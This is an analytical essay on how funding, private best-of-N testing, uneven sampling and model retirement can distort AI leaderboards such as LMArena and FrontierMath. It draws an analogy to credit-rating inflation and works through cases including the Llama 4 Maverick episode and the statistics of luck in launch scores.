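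Economists have described two ways in which such payments could raise ratings. One is ratings shopping, in which an issuer gets several ratings and publishes only the best. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed that this can raise ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each give an unbiased estimate of a bond's quality, with a typical error of one grade. If the issuer publishes only the highest, the published rating will be about 0.85 grades too high on average, and investors who don't know about the other two will overestimate the bond's quality. Skreta and Veldkamp argued that the problem is worst for complicated bonds, because agencies disagree more about them and issuers gain more by choosing.

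Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), also modeled agencies that may inflate their grades, weighing the fee for a good rating against the damage to their reputation if the bond fails. Agencies are more tempted to inflate grades when many investors trust ratings without checking, and in good times, when few bonds fail and expose inflated grades. Competition can make matters worse, because an issuer that dislikes one agency's grade can buy another's.

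*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the grades that Moody's and S&P gave to the same corporate bonds in the 1970s. When Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, S&P's grades were lower on average. After S&P also began to charge issuers, its grades rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.

The comparison with Moody's makes this result persuasive. If the bonds had become safer, Moody's should have raised its grades too, and the gap would have remained. S&P's grades also rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where it had most to gain from pleasing issuers. A general change of method at S&P would not easily explain this. The study shows that grades rose after issuers began to pay, but not which grades were more accurate, since S&P might have been too strict before.

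A rating agency's own analysts set its grades, so a manager who wants to please a client can pressure them, whereas Arena's visitors decide each battle without knowing which company they are helping. An agency can also please every client at once by raising all its bond grades, but Arena's scores are relative, so raising one model means lowering others. A bond issuer may be able to hide a rating it dislikes, which Arena's rules largely prevent for released models.

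In another respect, Arena faces less discipline than a credit rating agency. Companies eventually repay their bonds or default, so investors can count the defaults in each grade and see whether an agency was too generous. Arena scores have no comparable outcome to check them against. Providers can also choose which leaderboard results to advertise, even if each leaderboard treats them fairly. OpenAI, for example, was free to advertise GPT-6 Astra's high place on the Intelligence Index and omit its much lower place on Arena.

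### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over funding in AI evaluation involved a nonprofit, Epoch AI, which paid mathematicians to write a set of very hard problems called FrontierMath. Epoch presented the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch acknowledged the funding at about the same time. Its contract with OpenAI had prevented it from doing so earlier.

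A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, brought OpenAI's funding of the benchmark to wide attention in January 2025. Its writer reported that Epoch AI had still not told the problem writers about the funding in December, and that most of them had expected the questions and answers to stay private. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions and owned them. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 questions, which Epoch would keep to itself. Epoch wrote that because good tests at this scale are expensive to make, it had approached several possible funders before agreeing to work with OpenAI.

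OpenAI's funding gave it access to most of the FrontierMath problems. A laboratory with that access could train a model on the problems or use them to choose between versions. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o3, and Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. No one has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but Epoch could not check OpenAI's claim because the 50 reserved questions were not ready when OpenAI announced its result. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on those questions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

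Epoch tested the public version of o3 after its release in April 2025, and it scored about 10%. The December figure may still have been correct, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version on a different selection of problems, possibly with more computing power. But the difference shows why a result from the company that funded the test needed an independent check.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors at the start who was funding the work, who could see the data and how they would use it. It now names OpenAI as the funder on its benchmark page, mentions OpenAI's exclusive access to some of the problems and links to a conflict-of-interest statement.

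This kind of access is less of a danger on Arena, because visitors keep writing new questions that no provider can own in advance. But the episode shows that a nonprofit can also have a conflict of interest, and that a contract can keep readers from learning about it. Arena has said openly that it sells evaluations to laboratories but, like Epoch in November 2024, it does not give readers the names and terms they would need to judge a particular result.

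### Whether payment has moved an Arena score

Nobody has publicly shown that a payment to Arena raised or lowered a model's score. Singh and colleagues published before Arena sold evaluations, so they could not compare paying customers with other providers.

A study like the one on bond ratings would still be difficult today. It would need a list of Arena's customers, the dates when they began to pay, and a second ranking that did not depend on the same payments, to serve as the comparison as Moody's did. Researchers could then check whether companies rose more on Arena than on the other ranking after becoming customers. Scale's voting leaderboard is a poor choice for the second ranking because Scale has its own conflicts of interest. A fixed test such as the Intelligence Index is less closely related to voting, so models would move differently on the two rankings for many reasons unrelated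 to payments.

Differences between the rankings that are unrelated to money would make a small bias toward customers hard to detect. Suppose these differences typically put a model's Arena score 30 points from what the other ranking would predict. With 40 models from customers and 40 from other companies, the standard error of the comparison would be about 6.7 points. Researchers could detect an advantage of about 13 points with reasonable confidence, but would usually miss one of 7 points, which is the size of Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Argon.

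## Private testing and choosing which score to publish

A provider can raise its published score without anyone at Arena favouring it. It builds several versions of a model, tests each one on Arena under a code name, and releases the version that scores highest. Readers see that score but never learn how many other versions were tested. This is called the best-of-N strategy, and the unreleased versions are called private variants.

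The strategy resembles ratings shopping in the bond market, but a bond issuer seeks ratings for a single bond, while a provider's private variants can be different models. The winning variant's high score may be luck, because among many variants one will look better than it is, or it may be accurate because Arena's voters like that variant most. A provider may also release a different model from the one it tested, in which case the score doesn't apply to the product its customers get.

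The 2025 audit *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, brought private testing to wide attention. Much of the argument that followed arose because people confused luck with real differences between variants.

### Counting the private variants

The researchers' audit covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025, using about 2 million battles, most of them from Arena's public releases. Arena removes private variants' battles from those releases and does not publish how many variants each provider tests, so the researchers wrote a program to find them. It sampled about 150 battles a day from January to March 2025 and collected 5,864 in all. In each battle, the program asked both models who they were, then asked a question with one obvious answer, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. Arena discards battles in which a model reveals its identity,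 so the program should not have changed any scores.

On the main board, the program found 27 private variants whose replies named Meta as their developer, ten that named Google and seven that named Amazon. No other provider had more than two, except Cohere, which tested four for the study. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate board for models that work with images, for a total of 43. The researchers found no private variants from universities.

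A model's answer about who made it is imperfect evidence, and some of Arena's own experimental entries answered that they were ChatGPT. Of the 27 variants attributed to Meta, 17 identified themselves as Meta's at least ten times, while two did so only once. But even if only those 17 were Meta's, Meta still tested more variants than any other company. In its reply, LMArena disputed six of the paper's claims, but not this count.

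The researchers never saw the private scores, so the count does not show that Meta published its best result. The Llama 4 models that Meta was about to launch came in several sizes, so the 27 variants were probably not all candidates for the same release. The three months also fell just before that launch, and companies that launched at other times of year would have looked less active. Private testing was common across the industry. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models by the time the site had 3 million votes.

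The researchers also had a stake in the result. The lead authors worked at Cohere, which had entered five models or model families on Arena since March 2024. They began the study after noticing that one of these, Aya Expanse, seemed to appear in fewer battles than closed models. When they asked Arena about this in November 2024, they learned that some providers were testing several variants at once. The paper discloses this history, and its co-authors include researchers at Princeton, Stanford and other institutions with no models in the dispute. It also prints every code name and how often each model identified itself, so providers can correct the count. The researchers' stake matters more when they interpret the count, for example when they call the busiest companies "preferred providers".

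### How luck raises the best score

As with the bond grades, chance affects the scores of equally good private variants. Some receive slightly more favourable votes than they deserve, and the provider publishes the one with the highest score.

Singh and colleagues prove that this happens whenever chance affects the scores at all. Let F(x) be the chance that one variant scores below x. The chance that all N variants score below x is F(x)^N. The average gap between the best score and a typical one is

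E(best) − E(typical) = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

A number between 0 and 1 gets smaller when multiplied by itself, so the gap is always positive for two or more variants.

Its size depends on n, the number of votes for each variant. The best of N scores is too high, on average, by

overstatement = e_N × 347/√n

Here 347/√n is the standard error of a single score, as before, and e_N is the average highest value in N random draws from a standard bell curve. e_N is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

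| Equal variants tested | Overstatement with 3,000 votes each (points) | Overstatement with 1,000 votes each (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 17 |
| 27 | 13 | 22 |
| 50 | 14 | 25 |

The overstatement grows quickly over the first few variants tested and slowly after that. Testing 50 variants instead of 27 adds less than two points to it when each variant has 3,000 votes.

A 13-point lead raises a model's chance of winning a battle only from 50% to about 52%. Luck therefore cannot make a weak model look like a leading one, but it can decide the order at the top, where seven points separated first and second place on the text board of 22 November 2026.

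Selection also makes the printed margin of error misleading, because that margin is correct only for a variant picked before the test. A score from 3,000 votes has a 95% margin of about ±12 points, so an ordinary score has only a 2.5% chance of being more than 12 points too high. For the best score among 27 equally good variants, the chance is about 50%, because only one of the 27 needs to have been that lucky.

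New votes correct the error, because the winning variant is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. The speed of the correction depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. If it pools 3,000 test votes with m new ones, the overstatement shrinks to 3,000/(3,000 + m) of its original size.

| Fresh votes added to 3,000 test votes | Remaining overstatement, best of 27 (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13 |
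| 3,000 | 6 |
| 9,000 | 3 |
| 27,000 | 1 |

Scoring the model only on new votes removes the overstatement immediately. But the leaderboard would have to collect those votes first, so it could not publish a score on launch day.

LMArena replied to the audit with its own estimate, a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the paper's simulation, bases this estimate on simulated entries that started from real Arena data. The simple formula gives 14 points, so the two sides roughly agree on the size of the boost from luck but disagree on how much it matters. Arena calls the boost minimal because it fades as votes come in. That is right for a model that has been public for months, but companies and newspapers quote scores at launch, when few or no fresh votes have arrived. Launch scores do not always fall much, however. Gemini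 4 Carbon lost only one point in its first 24 days at the top.

### When voters really prefer the winning variant

Real variants are rarely identical, since a laboratory may train them on different data or with different settings, and some will suit Arena's voters better than others. Suppose the true Arena scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 3,000 votes each, chance adds noise with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points. The best of the 27 will score about 42 points above the average variant.

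True differences account for 400/440, or 91%, of the variance in the measured scores, so about 38 of the 42 points gained reflect the model's true strength and about 4 come from luck. Luck contributes less than it did among equal variants because true differences now largely determine which variant scores highest.

| Spread of true scores (points) | Real gain from the best of 27 | Gain from luck |
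|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 13 |
| 10 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 | 38 | 4 |
| 40 | 79 | 2 |

If there is any noticeable difference between variants, private testing raises scores mainly by helping providers find what Arena's voters like. Collecting new votes will not remove this gain, because the new voters like the same things.

Arena regards this as a benefit. *Feedback on Figure 7* says the paper confuses choosing a better model with random error, and that choosing a better model is part of a benchmark's job. In a statement reported by The Decoder, the team called it "a positive thing" if private testing helps models adapt to the preferences of millions of people.

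Whether that comparison holds depends on where the winning variant is worse than the others. According to Singh and colleagues, a laboratory often finishes development with several candidates that perform about equally well overall but are better at different tasks. The laboratory must compromise across many tests to choose one, and a clear lead on Arena can sway the decision. The released model may then be worse at tasks that few Arena visitors bring or that voters cannot judge, and neither the Arena score nor more votes would reveal this. Private tests also give the provider conversation data, so it can adapt to Arena through further training as well as through its choice of model.

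Unequal use of private testing causes a separate problem. The paper simulates a weaker model family whose provider tests many variants and a stronger one whose provider submits a single model, and finds that the weaker family can finish first. For example, suppose the stronger family is 20 points better on average, and both have a spread of 20 points. If the weaker family's provider tests ten variants with 3,000 votes each, its best will score about 32 points above the family's average. That puts it about 12 points ahead of the other provider's single entry, and about 9 of those points will reflect a real difference between the two models.

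Arena's voters do prefer the model that finished first, so the leaderboard ranks the two models correctly. But investors and journalists often read it as a ranking of the two companies' ability to build models, and that order is wrong. If the stronger provider also tested ten variants, it would lead again by about 20 points.

### The simulation and its correction

Arena directed most of its criticism at the simulation that estimates how much a provider gains from testing more variants. In the latest version of the paper, the average variant scores 1,200, and testing 20 private variants raises the best score by about 50 points. An earlier version claimed a gain of about 100 points from only ten variants, and a summary box in the latest version still includes that claim.

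*Feedback on Figure 7* objected that the original simulation contained no battles. The simulation drew random numbers from a bell curve centred on 1,200 and plotted the highest one. Its authors had chosen the width of the curve, which determined the result. In the revised version, they generate battles between models and calculate scores from them with the Bradley–Terry model, as Arena does. An appendix now separates identical variants from different ones. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the simulation's authors put the gain at 17.7 points. They use the approximation √(2 ln N) for e_N, which is too high when N is this small. The exact value gives a gain of 14.3 points.

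The revised simulation fixes the method, but it still depends on an assumption about how much variants differ. If each variant had 3,000 votes, their true scores would need a spread of about 26 points to produce a 50-point gain from 20 variants. By the calculation above, luck would account for fewer than 3 of the 50 points. The paper still describes the whole gain as a bias. Arena is right to object to that wording, because a more popular model has earned its higher score on a ranking of popularity.

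Arena has the results of more than 300 pre-release tests. It could settle how large the spread is by publishing the typical score difference between variants of the same model, without naming any company.

### Two experiments with Cohere's models

The researchers also tried best-of-N on the live site. One test used the two identical copies that scored 1,069 and 1,052. Both were copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model, and the researchers used only two to avoid taking up too much of voters' time. They present the result as the least a provider could gain, since only chance separated the copies.

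LMArena complained that the paper had left out the overlapping margins of error, although LMArena had supplied them. The latest version includes them. Margins of about 21 points correspond to roughly 1,000 votes for each copy, so the standard error of the difference is about 15 points. Identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time, so LMArena is right that the gap was not unusual. But the experiment was about how a provider can use ordinary random variation, and a provider that published only the higher score, 1,069, would have moved past four other models.

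In the second experiment, the researchers entered two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both had been finalists in Cohere's own selection, and each did slightly better than the other on some tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them.

This 38-point gap is more likely to be real, but the measurement is imprecise. The margins of error were again wide, up to 29 points for the higher variant, and the two ranges just overlap. The standard error of the difference is about 17 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 points to more than 70. The experiment suggests that two good candidates from one laboratory can differ noticeably on Arena, but one pair is not enough to show how much variants usually differ. Cohere's image models also may not be typical of the chatbots at the top of the text board.

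Singh, Nan and colleagues kept the two experiments and the simulation of two competing providers in their slides for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in late 2025. The experiments are stronger evidence than the simulation because they used Arena's real voters and did not rely on an assumed spread.

### Whether private testing was a secret

The paper alleges that an "unstated policy" at Arena let a few companies test many variants. LMArena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models on 1 March 2024, more than a year before the paper came out.

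Both are partly right. According to the 31 May 2024 version of the LMSYS (2024) policy page, a provider can test an unreleased model anonymously. Arena privately shares the rating and samples of up to 20% of the votes with the provider, which can withdraw the model before the test ends. Readers could have inferred that unfavourable results might never appear. But the page discusses one model at a time, and it neither mentions testing many variants at once nor limits their number. In its reply, LMArena promised that a future version would state explicitly that every provider could test several variants.

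Even if Arena allowed every provider to test models privately, only those that knew about the option could use it. Singh and colleagues infer from the absence of university models among the private tests that Arena told only certain providers. This evidence is indirect, because universities build fewer models and may have had no unreleased variants to test. The paper names no provider that asked for private tests and was refused. LMArena says large laboratories submit more models because they develop more, which explains part of the difference.

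The nine pre-release tests that LMArena ran for Cohere are weak evidence of what other small providers knew in 2024. According to the researchers, Cohere had never run a private test before 2025 and began only for the study. The tests show that LMArena accepted a smaller company's variants once that company knew to ask.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" gives another sign that testing multiple versions was already an established practice. Google's experimental Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini version regained the lead a day later. A company is unlikely to develop a new model from scratch in a week, so Google probably had several versions under test. That would explain the timing, but it does not show that either company picked a score that was high by chance.

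### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, in early April 2025. Meta's launch message, which the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog, advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version". That score put Meta in second place. But Meta had released a different version for download, and testers soon reported that Maverick performed much worse elsewhere than its rank implied.

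Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the model wrote longer answers than its rivals, with more formatting and many emoticons. Arena said that Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference", and that Meta had not interpreted Arena's policy the way Arena expected providers to.

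Arena then tested the version that people could download, and by 12 April it stood in 32nd place. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* noted that it ranked below older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder warned against reading too much into the position, because many models on the list had nearly the same score.

Luck cannot explain most of the gap between the experimental version, in second place, and the downloadable model, in 32nd. Even if Meta had chosen the experimental version from 27 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each, luck would have added only about 13 points to its score. The length and formatting of its answers explain some of its success, because it dropped to fifth place under style control, a statistical adjustment that removes their effect. It still ranked far above the downloadable model, so voters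 must also have liked something else about it, perhaps the tone or content of its answers.

Meta had partly disclosed the difference: the entry's name on Arena ended in "Experimental", and the launch message mentioned a chat version. As heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out, Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized models, but nothing told readers that the score did not apply to the freely available model. Meta explained that it experiments with many versions of its models. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality that users saw to online services that had not finished setting up the model. That may explain some complaints from the first few days, but it does not explain why Meta had entered a different model on Arena.

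Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a harsher account as he was leaving to start his own company. He told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had fallen out with Meta's management by then, but his description agrees with what Arena had already established about its own leaderboard.

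Tests that don't rely on votes placed Maverick between its two Arena results. It scored 50 on the Intelligence Index after Artificial Analysis corrected how it marked some answers, while the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 scored 53. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th among the 101 models that Epoch tracked at the time of Maverick's release. The lists include different models, so the positions are not directly comparable, but they suggest that Meta had released a competent model that was not the second best in the world.

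The case is also hard to reconcile with LMArena's reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Weeks after the retest, LMArena wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models. The experimental Maverick had held second place on the public list although Meta had not released it. The paper's conference abstract no longer names Meta but still says that a provider tested 27 private variants and then made one model public in second place. That wording is compatible with all three explanations for a high score, though only the switch between models has direct evidence in Maverick's case.

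### What the current rules require

Arena changed its rules after the Maverick case, and its policy on launches is now much more specific. A model can have a score on launch day if people can use it on Arena at that time and its provider publicly promises to make it generally available within two weeks. The 30 April version of the policy (Arena, 2026) also requires the provider to confirm in writing that the model Arena tested is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it has tested the public one. Arena also removes a model if its provider misses the two-week deadline.

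Under these rules, Meta would have had to enter the downloadable version of Maverick, release the experimental one, or sign a false statement. However, Arena relies on the provider's word unless someone discovers a difference between the tested and released models. This is easy with an open-weight model, which outsiders can download and compare, but harder when the provider runs the model on its own servers and can change it without announcing it. A provider may also release two real products, one adjusted for conversation and one for programming, put the first on Arena and let the public associate its score with both. In addition, the policy lists the written confirmation among the conditions for early release but does not repeat it for a model that a provider tests privately and then launches in the ordinary way.

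Providers can still test models privately and withdraw a variant before its test ends. Arena now states publicly that they can test several variants, subject to its capacity, which answers the complaint that only some companies knew this. Singh and colleagues had called for limits and disclosure, but the policy sets no maximum number of variants and does not require providers to reveal how many they tested or what the variants scored.

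Arena's remedy for luck is to label launch scores preliminary until "enough fresh votes" have come in. In 2025, LMArena planned to keep the label until a model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if its provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule covers every privately tested model, however few variants its provider tried, but doesn't specify a number of votes.

The policy also doesn't specify whether the old votes still count once the label is removed. Suppose a provider tests 27 equally strong variants with 2,000 votes each, and Arena removes the label after the winner receives another 2,000 votes. The winner's launch score would be about 16 points too high on average. If Arena pooled the old and new votes, the score would still be about 8 points too high on average when the label was removed. If it counted only the new votes, the score would not be inflated on average.

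If a provider published the scores of all its variants, readers could correct the best score for luck. For example, 27 variants with 3,000 votes each might average 1,450 points with a standard deviation of 21, and the best might score 1,492. Noise would account for about 9% of the variance, so a reader could subtract 9% of the best variant's 42-point lead over the average and estimate its true score at 1,488. If the variants were all equally good, the correction would be closer to 13 points. A reader who sees only the 1,492 cannot tell which correction to make, or whether to make one at all.

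## How often each model is shown and who gets the data

A provider that tests 27 private variants collects more of Arena's data than a provider that tests one, because it receives a real user's question from each battle that includes one of its models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues objected to this and to how Arena chooses which models appear in battles. They estimated each model's sampling rate, the share of a day's battles in which it appears, and found that some models' peak rates were ten times those of others.

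Unequal sampling could bias the scores, make some scores less certain than others, or give some providers more data to train on. Each of these possible harms needs its own evidence. A statistical correction might remove the bias, for example, but providers that received more data would still have it.

### Why uneven sampling need not bias a score

If model A beats model B 64% of the time, the expected gap between their ratings is 100 points, whether Arena shows the pair 100 times or 10,000 times. Extra battles make the estimate more precise but don't raise or lower it on average.

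The same holds for a whole list if the Bradley–Terry formula describes the voters correctly. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, A should beat C 76% of the time. All three pairings give the same gaps, so it doesn't matter which pairing Arena shows most.

But the results of different pairings can also be inconsistent. Suppose A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and C beats A 64% of the time. No set of scores fits all three results, so the fitted scores are a compromise, influenced most by the pair with the most battles. The table gives these scores with the average set to 1,000.

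| Share of battles (A–B, B–C, C–A) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 1,041 | 959 | 1,000 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 1,000 | 1,041 | 959 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 959 | 1,000 | 1,041 |

The voters have the same opinions in every row. When A–B battles make up 80% of the total, A ranks first because it mostly faces the model it usually beats. Whoever chooses the pairings could make any of the three models rank first.

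A circle this strong is extreme, but weaker ones could still affect a close race. If each model beat the next only 52% of the time, showing one pair in 80% of battles would put about 11 points between first and last place. Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points in November 2026.

### What reweighting corrects

Arena corrects for this by giving each battle less weight the more often its two models meet. When A and B meet eight times as often as the other pairs, each of their battles counts one eighth as much. All three pairs then have equal influence, and the three models return to 1,000 points each. LMArena's public ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, includes this weighting, so outsiders can calculate scores with and without it.

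The correction makes the scores less precise, because a few heavily weighted votes have a large influence. If Arena collected 10,000 votes in the 80–10–10 split and reweighted them, the scores would on average be about as uncertain as scores from 4,200 evenly spread votes. Arena's margins of error widened for this reason when it introduced the current weights in July 2025.

Giving every pair equal weight is also a choice, and it makes the scores depend on which models are on the list. Suppose B's provider adds a near-copy of B. A now has two opponents it usually beats, and C has two that usually beat it. With equal weights, A rises to about 24 points above both versions of B, and C falls to about 24 points below them, although no voter has changed their mind. A company with many similar models therefore has more influence on how other companies' models score. By the audit's count, Google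 had 15 public models on Arena in early 2025, and OpenAI had nine.

Another bias arises because Arena shows leading models more often, and a model may be leading by luck. Suppose a model's true strength is exactly at the cut-off for the top ten. After 1,000 votes, chance has typically put its score about 9 points too high or too low. If the score is too high, the model enters the top ten, and 9,000 more votes shrink the error to about 1 point. If it is too low, the model gets only 1,000 more votes, and its score is still about 4 points too low. Averaged over both cases, the score is nearly 2 points too low. Weighting votes by how often a pair has met doesn't remove this bias, but the bias is small and fades as votes accumulate. It lowers the scores of rarely shown models rather than raising those of the leaders.

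Arena claims that its scores remain unbiased however it sets the sampling. This is therefore close to right, as long as "unbiased" means that the scores match what the models would get if every pair on the list were compared equally often under the same conditions.

### What the audit found about sampling rates

The audit's figures come from the same three months of sampled battles as its count of private variants. For each model, the researchers recorded the day it appeared most often, leaving out days with fewer than 100 battles. The table shows some of the results.

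| Model | Provider | Busiest day in 2025 | Appearances in sampled battles | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "enigma" (private) | Google | 31 January | 52 of 152 | 34% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | OpenAI | 28 February | 34 of 100 | 34% |
| "anonymous-test" (private) | xAI | 28 February | 22 of 100 | 22% |
| "gaia" (private) | Meta | 19 March | 27 of 151 | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 20 January | 24 of 182 | 13% |
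| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 20 January | 23 of 182 | 13% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Allen Institute for AI | 19 March | 5 of 151 | 3.3% |
| "margherita-plain" (private) | Reka | 9 March | 5 of 151 | 3.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 17 January | 3 of 175 | 1.7% |

Each battle has two models, so if 60 models were equally likely to appear, each would have a sampling rate of 3.3%. The researchers encountered more than 60 public models over the three months, so the figure for Reka, a small start-up, is roughly an even share. Google's and OpenAI's figures are about ten times that.

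Each figure comes from a single day and a small sample, so the ratio of ten is rough. Chance alone could produce it from a true ratio anywhere between about four and twenty-five. Taking the highest of many daily figures also overstates the typical rate, especially for providers with more models and more days in the sample. Comparing average rates over the three months would have been fairer.

The table also suggests that the provider was not the only factor, since new and strong models seem to have appeared more often whoever made them. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which was old by then, had the lowest rate in the table. DeepSeek V3 and Phi-4, both open-weight models, appeared in about one battle in eight. GPT-4.5 had its busiest day just after its release. OLMo 2 32B was an exception among the new models. It was not a leading model, and it got only an even share in March 2025, the month given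 in its full name on Arena.

Private testing made up a large share of the sampled battles on some days. On 31 January, the Google variants "enigma" and "goblin" together filled 88 of the 304 places in those battles, or 29%.

### What ten times as many votes buys

A model with ten times as many votes has a margin of error about a third as wide (1/√10). Suppose Arena collects 10,000 votes in a day. A model with a 34% sampling rate gets 3,400 votes and a 95% margin of about ±12 points. A model with a 3.3% rate gets 330 votes and a margin of about ±38 points. The second model needs about ten days to match the first model's one-day precision.

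This delay matters most at launch, when a provider whose model appears rarely must either wait longer for a score or accept one that leaves its rank uncertain. Appearing rarely does not lower the score, because the margin of error widens equally in both directions.

Arena shows new models more often partly to settle their scores quickly. In an April 2025 post, LMArena gave this as one of two aims for its sampling, along with serving the best models. It said visitors wanted frequent access to the best models and wanted to be among the first to try the newest.

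Showing new models more often makes the ranking more precise, but showing models that have led for months more often adds little. After 40,000 votes, a model's margin of error is about ±3.4 points, and halving it would take another 120,000 votes. Those votes would improve the ranking more if they went to models with few votes. But visitors supply the votes and may prefer to see the leader, so Arena has a commercial reason to keep showing it often.

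Chiang and colleagues had proposed a rule for sampling by uncertainty in their original paper on Arena. Under that rule, the chance of showing a pair is proportional to

σ/√n − σ/√(n+1)

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has, and σ measures how unpredictable its results are. The formula gives how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty. A pair with 100 votes would be about 31 times as likely to be chosen as an equally unpredictable pair with 1,000.

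Singh and colleagues asked Arena to return to this rule and wrote that they had seen no evidence that the live site followed it. They also called the sampling rates inconsistent with Arena's stated policy, but they wrote in their own appendix that Arena gives higher weights to new models and to the top ten. The rates in the table fit that description fairly well.

### The current sampling rules

Arena's policy now requires at least one public model in every battle, and at least 20% of battles must be between public models only. Arena can still give some public models a higher chance of being shown than others. The policy sets no maximum rate for any model or provider, so a daily rate of 34% would be within the rules.

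The 20% rule allows a lot of private testing. If Arena used the whole allowance, 80% of battles would include an unreleased model, and unreleased models would fill 40% of all places. Sixty public models sharing the rest equally would each appear in 2% of battles instead of 3.3%, so their margins of error would be about 29% wider after the same number of days.

Every battle includes a public model, so two private variants from the same lab are never compared directly. The lab has to compare them through their results against other models, which takes more votes. This slows best-of-N testing a little, but it also means each variant uses up battles with public models.

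### Retiring models

If all 427 models on Arena's text board in November 2026 appeared equally often, each would take part in fewer than 0.5% of battles, and a new model would take a long time to get a reliable score. Arena therefore retires older and weaker models from new battles, so their scores are based on old votes.

The audit found that 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten or fewer battles in March and April 2025, while Arena's published code listed only 47 models as retired. The audit describes all 205 as "silently deprecated", meaning that Arena stopped showing them without telling anyone. Its own percentages imply that some of the 205 were on the official list, so this is an overcount. Arena probably retired just under 170 models without listing them, still several times the official figure.

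About 88% of open models had stopped appearing in regular battles, compared with 80% of proprietary models. Proprietary models were therefore more than 1.5 times as likely to still be appearing.

At the time, Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" more than three providers offered better models at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues pointed out that nobody could audit this rule. "And/or" leaves unclear whether one condition is enough, and many open models have no single price. They proposed retiring the bottom 30% of each group (proprietary, open-weight and open-source models). This rule would be easy to check, but if open models were weaker on average, Arena would keep running battles with some that were worse than the proprietary models it had retired.

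Arena accepted the complaint about secrecy. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised a public list of retired models from 15 June 2025, and the current policy keeps that promise. But the criteria for retiring models have become looser. Arena reserves the right to retire models and gives examples of reasons, but the policy no longer mentions a minimum number of votes.

### How a retirement can reorder the other models

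Retiring a model can also change the scores of models that stay. Singh and colleagues showed this by simulating four models, A to D, and two kinds of task. Most of the first 1,000 battles used one task, and most of the next 1,000 used the other. They ran the simulation once with all four models throughout and once with D retired halfway through.

The paper publishes the win rates used in the simulation, so the effect is easy to calculate for the simplest case, where the task changes completely halfway through. The percentages below are each model's average win rate against the other three, counting a tie as half a win.

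| Model | First task | Second task | Rank if D stays | Rank if D retires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | 67% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 72% | 40% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 53% | 30% | 4 | 3 |
| D | 27% | 63% | 3 | 4 |

D is poor at the first task and good at the second, so retiring it early freezes its score at its lowest point. It also changes the other models' scores. On the second task, A would have beaten D 80% of the time and B would have lost to D 80% of the time, so A misses out on wins and B avoids losses. B therefore overtakes A, although neither model has changed.

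The simulation used Arena's code from before the July 2025 reweighting. Reweighting would not have changed the ranking, since giving every pair equal weight produces the same order (B, A, C, D). It corrects for the number of battles D had, but not for all of them being on the first task.

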